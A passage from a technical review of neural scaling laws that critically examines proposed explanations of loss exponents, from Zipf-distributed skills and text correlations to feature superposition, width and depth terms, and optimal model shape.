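Most of these slopes come from one or two decades (tenfold ranges) of rank. Over so short a range, a straight line on logarithmic axes fits almost any smoothly falling curve well. For example, if a curve's slope on these axes changes steadily from −1.0 to −1.5 over two decades, the best straight line has a slope of −1.25 and explains 99.7% of the variation, slightly more than Ayonrinde's fit to the middle ranks. In the quantization model, the slopes at the two ends of that curve correspond to parameter exponents of 0 and 0.5, and every fit to language models in the first section falls within that range. If the curve keeps bending at the same rate for two more decades, the line overestimates the frequency at the end by a factor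 of 12.

Sorting features by their observed counts also introduces bias. If 1,000 equally common features are observed 10,000 times in total, each should appear ten times on average, but by chance the most frequent will appear about 21 times and the least frequent about twice. Sorted by count, they form a smoothly falling curve, as if some features were more common than others. The bias is strongest for rare features, whose counts are low. Ranking the features on one half of the data and measuring their frequencies on the other half removes most of it.

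The predicted exponent, a − 1, is also very sensitive to errors in a. If the true value of a is 1.08, an error of 0.05 changes the prediction by more than 60%. The relevant ranks are also far down the list. If the number of skills grows in proportion to the number of parameters, the loss curve between a billion and a hundred billion parameters depends on a hundredfold range of ranks that small models have not reached. A good fit between ranks 100 and 10,000 is not direct evidence about that range.

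Even if the slope were firmly established as 1, we could infer little about its cause. *Zipf's law arises naturally in structured, high-dimensional data* (2014) shows that models with a hidden variable generally produce Zipf's law under two mild conditions. In recordings of groups of neurons, for example, a changing stimulus makes the overall firing rate vary widely, and the frequencies of the activity patterns then follow Zipf's law without any special arrangement of the individual patterns. This result applies to whole patterns rather than single features, but it makes a slope near 1 unsurprising in many kinds of complex data.

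### Predicting the exponent from correlations in text

*Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) uses two directly measurable properties of text, rather than features, to predict how fast the loss falls as the amount of training data grows.

The first is how much a longer context helps. Let H_n be the lowest possible average loss for a predictor that sees only the previous n tokens. It falls towards a limit H_∞ as n grows, and they assume that it does so as a power law. The other property is how strongly tokens at a distance n depend on each other. For every pair of token types, they compare how often the two occur n positions apart with how often they would do so by chance. This gives a large table, and the largest singular value of the table, C(n), measures its strongest pattern. They assume that C(n) also falls as a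 power law:

H_n − H_∞ ∝ n^(−u) and C(n) ∝ n^(−v)

With D training tokens, random noise in the table is of order 1/√D. A network can use the dependence at distance n only if it stands out from the noise, so the longest usable distance n* satisfies

(n*)^(−v) ≈ D^(−1/2), which gives n* ∝ D^(1/(2v))

If the network makes good use of everything within that distance and nothing beyond it, its excess loss is (n*)^(−u), and therefore

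α_D = u / (2v)

| Dataset | u | v | Predicted α_D |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories (generated short stories) | 0.325 ± 0.003 | 0.88 ± 0.06 | 0.185 ± 0.013 |
| WikiText (Wikipedia articles) | 0.265 ± 0.016 | 0.94 ± 0.16 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |

On TinyStories, ten times as much data extends the usable distance by a factor of about 3.7 and lowers the loss by about a third.

Cagnetta and colleagues then trained transformers from scratch on different amounts of each dataset. On WikiText the measured exponent agreed with the prediction, within its 95% interval, using all eight data sizes. On TinyStories it agreed for up to ten of the first twelve sizes. They also separated the loss by the length of the available context, which gave quite different curves. When they rescaled the axes using u and v, the curves approximately overlapped. This is a stricter test than matching a single slope, because many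 curves have to agree at once. For one architecture on TinyStories, the match looked best with v between 0.6 and 0.7, below the measured range, and they did not explain why.

The theory has no freely fitted parameters, but only v comes from counts in the raw text alone. H_n cannot be found by counting because the number of possible contexts grows exponentially with n, so u was estimated from the losses of trained models. Several architectures, including one that only looks up matching sequences in the data, gave consistent values, so u seems to be a property of the text. The formula still uses one measurement on trained models to predict another.

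Its range is also short, since the usable distance was only a few tens of tokens, or a few sentences, at their largest data sizes. Correlations in WikiText decay in two stages, and they fitted v to the first, which ends at about 32 tokens. If more data extended the usable distance into the second stage, where v is different, the formula would predict a different exponent. Models with contexts of 100,000 tokens, trained on trillions of tokens, are far outside the range they tested.

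The theory and the quantization model both attribute the exponent to the data, but the theory derives it from a power law in distances between tokens, and the quantization model from a power law in skill frequencies. The measurements cannot distinguish these explanations, because the quantization formula α_D = (a−1)/a also gives the exponents 0.185 and 0.141 if a ≈ 1.23 and a ≈ 1.16, which are plausible exponents for skill frequencies.

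Both values are well below one third, so they are harder to reconcile with Liu and Gore's view that the exponent for data is one third whatever the text. The comparison is imperfect because Cagnetta and colleagues fit the total loss, while Liu and Gore fit the excess above a floor, which gives larger exponents. The difference between the two datasets is also weak evidence, at about 1.6 standard errors.

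Zipf's law might still be the origin of the other power laws. Dębowski (2025), in *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis*, deduces scaling laws from Zipf's law in steps, with an explicit assumption at each one. Zipf's law leads to Heaps' law, which says that the number of different words in a text grows as a power of its length. The calculation is the same as for the number of skills that appear in D training examples, and it gives D^(1/a). Under further assumptions, Heaps' law leads to Hilberg's hypothesis, a power law for how the unpredictability of a passage grows with its length. The assumption about H_n above is another form of that hypothesis, and scaling laws follow from it. Cagnetta and colleagues consider the construction highly stylized and doubt that it captures long-range dependencies in language.

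### Scaling laws from data without power laws

All of these theories start from a power law in the data. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* tests whether scaling laws require one by training transformers on random walks over graphs, which are sets of nodes joined by links. The main experiment used 8,192 nodes and about 53,000 links placed at random, so each node had about 13 neighbours. A walker moves to a random neighbour at every step, and the network predicts the next node from those already visited. The data contain no power law, because all nodes are about equally common, all neighbours of a node are equally likely, and correlations along the walk decay exponentially.

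The loss of two-layer transformers still followed a power law. The loss above a fitted floor fell with an average exponent of 1.03 in parameters and 0.75 in data. An exponential curve with the same number of fitted constants had a squared error about 7 times larger for parameters and 24 times larger for data.

If every transition in such data is a separate skill and all are equally common, the quantization model instead predicts that the loss falls in a straight line until the network has learned them all, because each newly learned transition lowers the loss by the same amount. A power law in the amount of data is easier to explain. A program that counts transitions estimates each probability with some random error, and its excess loss falls as 1/D because the errors average out. The transformers improved more slowly than that. The overlap account may be relevant to the scaling with parameters.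 The parameter counts include the table of node vectors, which makes up most of a narrow network, so the parameter count there is nearly proportional to width, and an exponent of 1 in parameters would be close to a 1/m law.

The results were similar on a graph where the number of links per node follows a power law, though the fit for parameters was somewhat worse. Giving the links unequal weights, without a power law, made the fits cleaner. So the structure of the data can affect how well a power law describes the loss, but a power law in the loss is not evidence of one in the data.

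These experiments used small networks on a task that amounts to memorizing a table, so they do not show what produces the power law in language. To get closer to real language, the same study trained two-layer transformers on increasingly realistic text. The simplest text came from a bigram model, in which each token depends only on the previous one, and more realistic text came from small transformers trained on web text.

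| Training data | α_N | α_D |
|---|---|---|
| Random walk on a graph | 1.03 | 0.75 |
| Text from a bigram model | 0.98 | 0.55 |
| Text from a one-layer transformer | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Text from a two-layer transformer | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Real web text | about 0.5 | about 0.5 |

The bigram model reproduces the token frequencies of real text almost exactly, apart from the effect of removing its rarest pairs. But its parameter exponent is about twice that of real text, so token frequencies alone cannot determine the exponent. These rows differ mainly in how much the earlier context helps to predict the next token.

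The exponent for real text also depended on how the researchers trained the networks. The value of about 0.5 comes from maximal update parameterization, which adjusts the initial weights and learning rates to the network's width. With the standard scheme, and with somewhat longer contexts and larger batches, the average exponent was 0.35. Under the quantization model, these values would imply a = 1.5 and a = 1.35 for the same kind of text. The frequencies of skills in the text cannot depend on the training scheme, so at least one exponent does not measure them.

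## Does the loss of language models fall with width as the overlap account predicts?

In toy models that store every feature, the loss falls as 1/m, where m is the model's width, because the squared overlaps between feature vectors do. Liu, Liu and Gore, who developed this account, also tested it on four families of open language models (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia) with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They examined the output matrix, which has one row per token and multiplies the final hidden vector of m numbers to produce the logits. This matrix resembles the reading step of the toy model, with tokens in place of features.

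Every token had an output vector of nonzero length in all the models. The vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens is far larger than the width (768 in the smallest GPT-2), so the vectors have to overlap. Liu, Liu and Gore concluded that the models are in strong superposition. The mean squared overlap fell roughly as 1/m, where m is the width.

Neither result is a demanding test. A token with a zero vector would get the same logit in every context, so training strongly favors nonzero vectors. Random directions also have a mean squared overlap of 1/m, so the second result shows only that the token vectors spread over all the dimensions rather than a few.

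The loss itself is more informative. Liu, Liu and Gore measured it on four text collections and fitted

L = C / m^(α_m) + offset

with a separate offset for each of the 16 combinations of model family and text collection. The families use different tokenizers and training data, and some texts are harder to predict than others, so a single offset would not fit. Only C and α_m were common to all the models. The fit therefore had 18 parameters, 16 of them offsets, and gave α_m = 0.91 ± 0.04. This is similar to the toy networks, whose exponents ranged from 0.89 to 1.01, but more than two standard errors below 1. The offsets also do the same job as the irreducible loss in the Chinchilla formula, and a fitted exponent depends heavily on such constants. Here only the differences between models of the same family determine it.

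They also converted the Chinchilla exponent. In those models the number of parameters grew with width m as m^2.52, so a loss that falls as N^(−0.35) falls as m^(−0.88). This exponent is close to 1, but it adds no separate evidence about width, because any theory that predicts an exponent of about 0.35 in parameters would give the same result. The conversion also carries over the uncertainty about the loss floor. The exponent of 0.076 that Kaplan and colleagues found without a floor would become 0.19.

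### From squared overlaps to cross-entropy

The toy model minimises squared error, whereas a language model's loss is cross-entropy, which is based on logarithms of probabilities. Liu, Liu and Gore argue that, to leading order, cross-entropy also depends on the squared overlaps. We can check this in a simple case.

Suppose that the context makes the next token, i, certain. Let all n output vectors have length 1, and let the hidden vector point exactly along the vector of token i, with length s. Token i then has a logit of s, and any other token j has a logit of s·o_j, where o_j is the overlap between the two output vectors. The loss is

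L = ln(1 + e^(−s) · Σ_(j≠i) e^(s·o_j))

If the products s·o_j are small, each exponential is about 1 + s·o_j + s²o_j²/2. If the vectors also cover all directions evenly, positive and negative overlaps nearly cancel, so the linear term drops out, and the squared overlaps average 1/m. This leaves

L ≈ ln(1 + K) + K/(1 + K) · s²/(2m), where K = (n − 1) · e^(−s)

The first term does not depend on the width. The second is the loss caused by the overlaps, and it falls as 1/m. With 50,000 tokens and s = 10, it is 0.035 nats at a width of 1,000 and half that at 2,000.

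The result's weakest assumption is that s also stays the same as networks get wider. A network could lower the loss much faster by lengthening its hidden vectors. At a width of 1,000 and s = 20, the total loss in this example is about 0.0001 nats, and the overlaps hardly matter. So a token that the context makes certain need not contribute to a 1/m law.

Uncertainty about the next token is a better reason for s to stay limited. When several tokens are possible, the best logits are finite, and for small errors the excess loss is about half the variance of the logit errors, weighted by the tokens' probabilities. If these errors are overlaps multiplied by a hidden vector of fixed length, their variance and the excess loss both fall as 1/m. This argument still assumes that the errors come from overlaps and that training cannot arrange the vectors so that overlaps rarely matter, for example by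 keeping the vectors of tokens that often compete well separated.

### Tokens, hidden layers and depth

Tokens are convenient stand-ins for features. Their frequencies follow a power law with an exponent near 1, and at that exponent the toy networks follow the 1/m law. But a language model also has to represent features that have no row in the output matrix, such as the topic of a text or an open bracket. It could give every token a vector and still fail to represent most of the rarer features in earlier layers.

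Shi and colleagues raised a related objection in their September 2026 survey of superposition. They accept that the measurements support one interpretation of the output layer, but conclude that the measurements do not identify what makes the loss scale throughout the network. They see a matching exponent as a reason to run further tests, such as checking whether measured interference predicts how the loss responds when width or feature statistics change.

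The fitted effect of width may also include an effect of depth, because larger models in these families are usually deeper as well as wider. Isolating width would require varying it at a fixed depth. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* comes close, since all the networks in its text experiments had two layers. On web text, the loss fell with parameter count with an exponent of 0.35 or about 0.5, depending on the training scheme. The parameter count of such a network grows with width m as m if the table of token vectors dominates and as m² if the layers do, so these results correspond to a width exponent somewhere between 0.35 and 1. This range is too broad to test the 1/m law.

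### A separate law for depth

Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026), some of whom also developed the overlap account, took up the depth problem in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*. They considered three ways a network could use extra layers. Each layer could build more abstract concepts from those of the layer before. The layers could follow a smooth path in small steps, as a numerical solver does. Or each layer could make its own rough attempt at the same transformation, so that the layers' errors partly cancel.

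To see which of these resembles real models, they measured the angle by which each layer turns the hidden vector. In a Pythia model with 410 million parameters and 24 layers, the first and last layers turned it by nearly 90 degrees, while the middle layers turned it by small, similar angles for 99.6% of tokens. Of the remaining tokens they checked, most were the first in their documents. In deeper Pythia models each middle layer turned the vector less, and the average angle fell roughly as one over the depth. If extra layers instead added new levels of abstraction, the early layers of deep and shallow networks should look alike. Successive updates also pointed in almost unrelated directions, which does not fit a smooth path.

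They then trained small networks with 6 to 48 layers to imitate a fixed network of 128 layers. When all layers of the fixed network had the same weights, its hidden vectors followed a smooth path, and the excess loss of the trained networks eventually fell with depth with an exponent of about 3. When each layer had its own random weights, the exponent stayed close to 1. They concluded that most layers of language models work by averaging.

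Peng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Inverse-Depth Scaling From Nonlinearity In Attention*, give an exact formula for the effect of averaging. If a network's output is the average of ℓ separate predictions, its mean squared error is

C + (A − C)/ℓ

where A is the average squared error of a single prediction, and C is the average product of the errors of two different predictions. Errors that all layers share remain in C however deep the network is, and the rest average out. This formula holds for any set of predictions, so the loss falls as 1/ℓ only if A and C settle to constants as the depth increases.

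A and C did settle in their experiments, which trained simplified transformers to find the two context examples most similar to a new input and average their labels. The part of the loss above a floor fell roughly as one over the depth for every data distribution they tried. *Attention*, the operation a transformer uses to draw information from earlier tokens, normally uses a softmax to concentrate on a few of them. This concentration let the network improve on strong and weak directions in the data at the same time.

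Without the softmax, networks stopped improving on this task after one or two layers. On an easier task, where the network needs only the closest example, they learned the strongest directions in the first few layers and the weaker ones in later layers. The depth exponent on that task depended on the data. For networks that repeat the same update in every layer, it is (a − 1)/a if the variance along the k-th direction falls as k^(−a) and all directions matter equally for the labels. The quantization model gives the same formula for training steps, since such a layer acts like a step of gradient descent. For depth, as for width, the question is whether a network handles the important directions first or all of them together.

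The design of the main experiment by Peng and colleagues almost builds in the averaging. Earlier layers do not change what later layers read, so the layers work in parallel and the network adds up their results. A version with updates between layers showed similar signs of the 1/ℓ law, but Peng and colleagues have no theory for it.

For evidence from language models, Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues split the size term of the Chinchilla formula in two:

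L = c_m / m^(α_m) + c_ℓ / ℓ^(α_ℓ) + c_D / D^(α_D) + L_0

They fitted the formula's seven parameters to the losses that Besiroglu and colleagues had reconstructed, after dropping the 40 points with the highest loss. The remaining 203 points gave α_m = 0.98 ± 0.08, α_ℓ = 1.2 ± 0.3 and α_D = 0.30 ± 0.01, with an average error of 0.4%. The depth exponent α_ℓ is the least certain because depth in these models grew roughly as m^0.67, so only departures from this trend can separate the effect of depth from that of width. Refitting the formula to resampled data gave a depth exponent of 1.01 ± 0.02. This range is much narrower than that of the main estimate and excludes its central value of 1.2, so it probably understates the uncertainty.

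The combination of the width and depth terms could explain why the exponents for width alone were near 0.9. If depth grows as m^0.67, the depth term falls as m^(−0.67), while the width term falls as m^(−1). When the width term is twice as large as the depth term, the local exponent of their sum is (2/3) · 1 + (1/3) · 0.67, or about 0.89.

### One formula for time, width and depth

Liu and Gore combined the width and depth laws with the one-third law for training time:

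L = c_τ/τ^(1/3) + c_m/m + c_ℓ/ℓ + L_0

Here τ is the sum of the learning rates over all training steps. They think the exponents come from general mechanisms (the softmax, overlapping features and averaging across layers), and that the data and architecture affect only the coefficients. They call this *neural scaling universality*, after the physicists' term for systems that differ in detail but share the same exponents. If they are right, a better architecture or optimizer within this class would lower the loss curve without making it steeper. Their example is the optimizer Muon, which seems to train faster than Adam by a constant factor.

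The formula also leads to a law in the number of parameters. A transformer has about N = 12m²ℓ parameters if it is large. At a fixed N, the depth is ℓ = N/(12m²), so the width and depth terms together are

c_m/m + 12 c_ℓ m²/N

Widening the network shrinks the first term and increases the second, because it leaves fewer layers. Setting the derivative to zero gives

m³ = c_m N / (24 c_ℓ), and therefore m/ℓ = c_m / (2c_ℓ)

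The best ratio of width to depth does not depend on size, so both grow as N^(1/3). At this ratio the width term is twice the depth term, and their sum is

3^(4/3) · c_m^(2/3) · c_ℓ^(1/3) · N^(−1/3)

For the Chinchilla models, Liu and Gore estimated c_m = 381 and c_ℓ = 2.98, so the best ratio of width to depth is about 64. A network with 10 billion parameters should then have a width of about 3,760 and 59 layers, with 0.10 nats of loss from its limited width and 0.05 from its limited depth. Any ratio between about 24 and 156 keeps the sum of these two losses within a tenth of its minimum.

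If each step uses new text and the learning rate is constant, τ is proportional to the number of training tokens D, and the time term becomes c_D/D^(1/3). Compute is about 6ND. For a fixed amount of compute, loss is lowest when the terms in N and D are equal. The excess loss then falls as compute to the power −1/6, so halving it takes 64 times as much compute. The refitted Chinchilla formula gives a similar exponent, −0.178.

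Liu and Gore think that pretraining is limited mainly by the number of steps and less by the amount of unique text, so reusing text could help as much as collecting more. The Chinchilla and Farseer runs can't test this because every step used new text. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, more unique text still lowered the loss considerably, even when the researchers tuned the number of passes over the data. However, those datasets had at most 400 million tokens, and Liu and Gore make their claim only for datasets that are already large and diverse.

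### How well the formula fits

In their main fits, Liu and Gore fix the exponents at 1, 1 and 1/3 and adjust only the coefficients. As a check, they also let the exponents vary. The table compares these results with the earlier seven-parameter fit.

| Data | Points kept | Width | Depth | Parameters | Time or data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted | – | 1 | 1 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Chinchilla, earlier fit | 203 of 243 | 0.98 ± 0.08 | 1.2 ± 0.3 | – | 0.30 ± 0.01 |
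| Chinchilla, later fit | 235 of 245 | 0.87 ± 0.06 | 0.97 ± 0.20 | – | 0.34 ± 0.01 |
| Farseer | 324 of 404 | – | – | 0.30 ± 0.01 | 0.349 ± 0.009 |
| Pythia, four models | – | – | – | – | 0.31 to 0.37 |

These exponents are all fairly close to the predictions, but several are two or three standard errors away. The two Chinchilla fits use almost the same data, but their exponents for D differ by about three standard errors. The fits differ mainly in which points they leave out.

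The choice of points matters even more for Farseer. Liu and Gore dropped the 80 runs with the highest loss because they judged that these runs had trained too little for the law to apply. They chose the number 80 because it minimised the standard errors of the fitted coefficients. Without these runs the data exponent is 0.35, whereas Videau and colleagues fitted all the runs and got 0.24. With the exponents fixed at one third, the floor is 1.54 nats instead of 0.45. The formula may well describe only well-trained models, but then the match with one third depends on which models count as well trained.

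Liu and Gore first estimated the loss that each Pythia model would reach after unlimited training. They then fitted c_m, c_ℓ and L_0 to six of these estimates, leaving out the two smallest models. Fitting three coefficients to six points is a weak test of the formula's width and depth terms. In the Farseer runs, width is exactly proportional to depth, so these runs can't distinguish the two terms.

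They also found that the lowest loss at each level of compute fell almost perfectly as compute to the power −1/6. But they had located these lowest points by fitting curves that already contained the one-third exponents, so this is not independent confirmation.

The derivation also assumes that the errors from width, depth and time simply add, because their interactions become negligible in large, well-trained models. The formulas of Videau and colleagues and of *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, which let size and data interact, both predicted losses better than the additive formula. These results suggest that interactions matter at the sizes researchers have measured, but they do not rule out an additive law at very large scale.

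The size of the width term is also hard to explain by token overlaps alone. With c_m = 381, the term is 0.38 nats at a width of 1,000, but in the single-token calculation above, overlaps at that width add at most about 0.04 nats to the loss for any value of s. Most of the fitted term would therefore have to come from other features, from hidden vectors that contain many features at once, or from something unrelated to overlaps.

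A different problem with the claim that exponents are universal is that the three model families are all transformers trained on general text, so their agreement is weak evidence that the exponents would stay the same on other data. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, the exponent in parameters was about twice as large on simple artificial data as on web text. Liu and Gore accept that exponents can depend on the data, but suggest that this happens in an early phase of training, when predicted distributions are still fairly flat. They cite as an example the data exponents of 0.14 to 0.19 that Cagnetta and colleagues derived from language statistics, which are similar to the exponents in the early part of training curves.

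### Networks of equal size and different shape

Width and depth usually grow together, so networks with the same number of parameters but different shapes are a sharper test. Kaplan and colleagues compared such networks in 2020 and found that one with 6 layers and a width of 4,288 came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 layers and a width of 1,600. In the formula with the Chinchilla coefficients, the width and depth terms add up to 0.59 nats for the first network and 0.30 for the second, a gap several times larger than 3% of a typical loss. The formula therefore seems to overestimate how much having few layers raises the loss. However, the Kaplan and Chinchilla studies used different data and tokenizers, and the formula may not apply to a network with only six layers.

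Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws*, trained transformers of 152 shapes at 12 sizes, from 300,000 to 50 million parameters, and fitted a smooth curve to the results to find the best depth and width at each size. The best depth grew as N^0.46 and the best width as about N^0.27, where N is the number of parameters. The combined formula predicts N^(1/3) for both, whatever its coefficients. At 50 million parameters, the best network they tried had 40 layers, while the formula with the Chinchilla coefficients gives about 10.

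Part of the explanation may be that these models read single bytes and so have a vocabulary of only 256. With the usual proportions, a network with 50 million parameters and 40 layers has a width of about 320, so its output vectors do not need to overlap, which may make extra width less valuable. The networks were also small and were all trained with the same recipe, and the best recipe may vary with depth.

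To explain why some shapes do better, Sun and colleagues extend the idea of overlap from one layer to the whole network. They compute the matrix J of derivatives of each output with respect to each input, and average JᵀJ over many input samples. An entry of the averaged matrix is large if two inputs tend to move the outputs in the same way. The overall size of the matrix, F, therefore grows with both how strongly the outputs respond and how much the responses overlap, which they call *gradient superposition*.

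From 10 million parameters upwards, shapes with a lower loss also had a lower F, with a correlation of at least 0.95 at each size. There was no such relation at 1 and 1.6 million parameters. They propose that a poor shape amplifies the errors a network makes in fitting its training data, which raises both F and the loss. They proved this for linear regression with noisy labels. Without noise, the relation reverses when there are fewer examples than parameters, so a low F doesn't always go with a low loss.

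This measure avoids one weakness of the output-layer test because it covers the whole computation. But F combines the strength and overlap of responses in one number, so it can fall without any change in overlap. Among the best networks at each size, the number of parameters predicted the loss better than F did. Sun and colleagues say that to show that error amplification causes the differences between shapes, they would need to change it while holding the architecture fixed.

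In *On Implications of Scaling Laws on Feature Superposition*, Katta (2024) argued from the small effect of shape that something is wrong with superposition itself. Katta considered two networks with the same number of parameters and equal loss, one twice as wide as the other but with a quarter of the layers. The wider network has half as many neurons in total (width times depth). If both have learned the same features and spread them over their layers, the wider network must fit twice as many features into each dimension.

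According to compressed sensing, the number of features that fit into a dimension depends on how sparse they are. A feature's sparsity is a property of the text, so it is the same for both networks. Katta concludes that two claims cannot both be true: that superposition is a complete theory of how networks represent features, and that networks with equal loss on the same data learn the same features.

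The argument has two gaps. First, compressed sensing gives the maximum number of features that fit, so a network below that limit can pack its features more densely without making them sparser. Second, Katta divides the features among the layers, but transformer layers add their results to a running hidden vector, so a feature can stay in that vector through many layers. If every layer holds most of the features, the wider network has fewer of them per dimension.

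The combined formula shows how two such networks could reach the same loss, one with a width of 1,024 and 48 layers and the other with a width of 2,048 and 12 layers. With the Chinchilla coefficients, limited width adds 0.37 nats to the narrow network's loss and limited depth adds 0.06. For the wide network, these figures are 0.19 and 0.25. Both total about 0.43, so the networks could store the same features and still make different kinds of errors. They need not have the same degree of superposition to perform equally well.

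Katta argues that performance depends on the number of parameters, while storage depends on the number of neurons. One remedy Katta considers is a representation whose capacity grows as m² instead of m. Shi and colleagues describe a similar distinction in a 2024 theorem by Adler and Shavit. The number of sparse on-off features that a layer of width m can store grows exponentially with m. But a network of that width, with fixed depth and numerical precision, can compute at most on the order of m²/ln m outputs if it must be able to implement every function in certain families of logical tasks. This limit comes from counting the parameters needed to specify the function. The toy models behind the 1/m law only store features and read them back, so they leave out the parameters needed to compute new ones.
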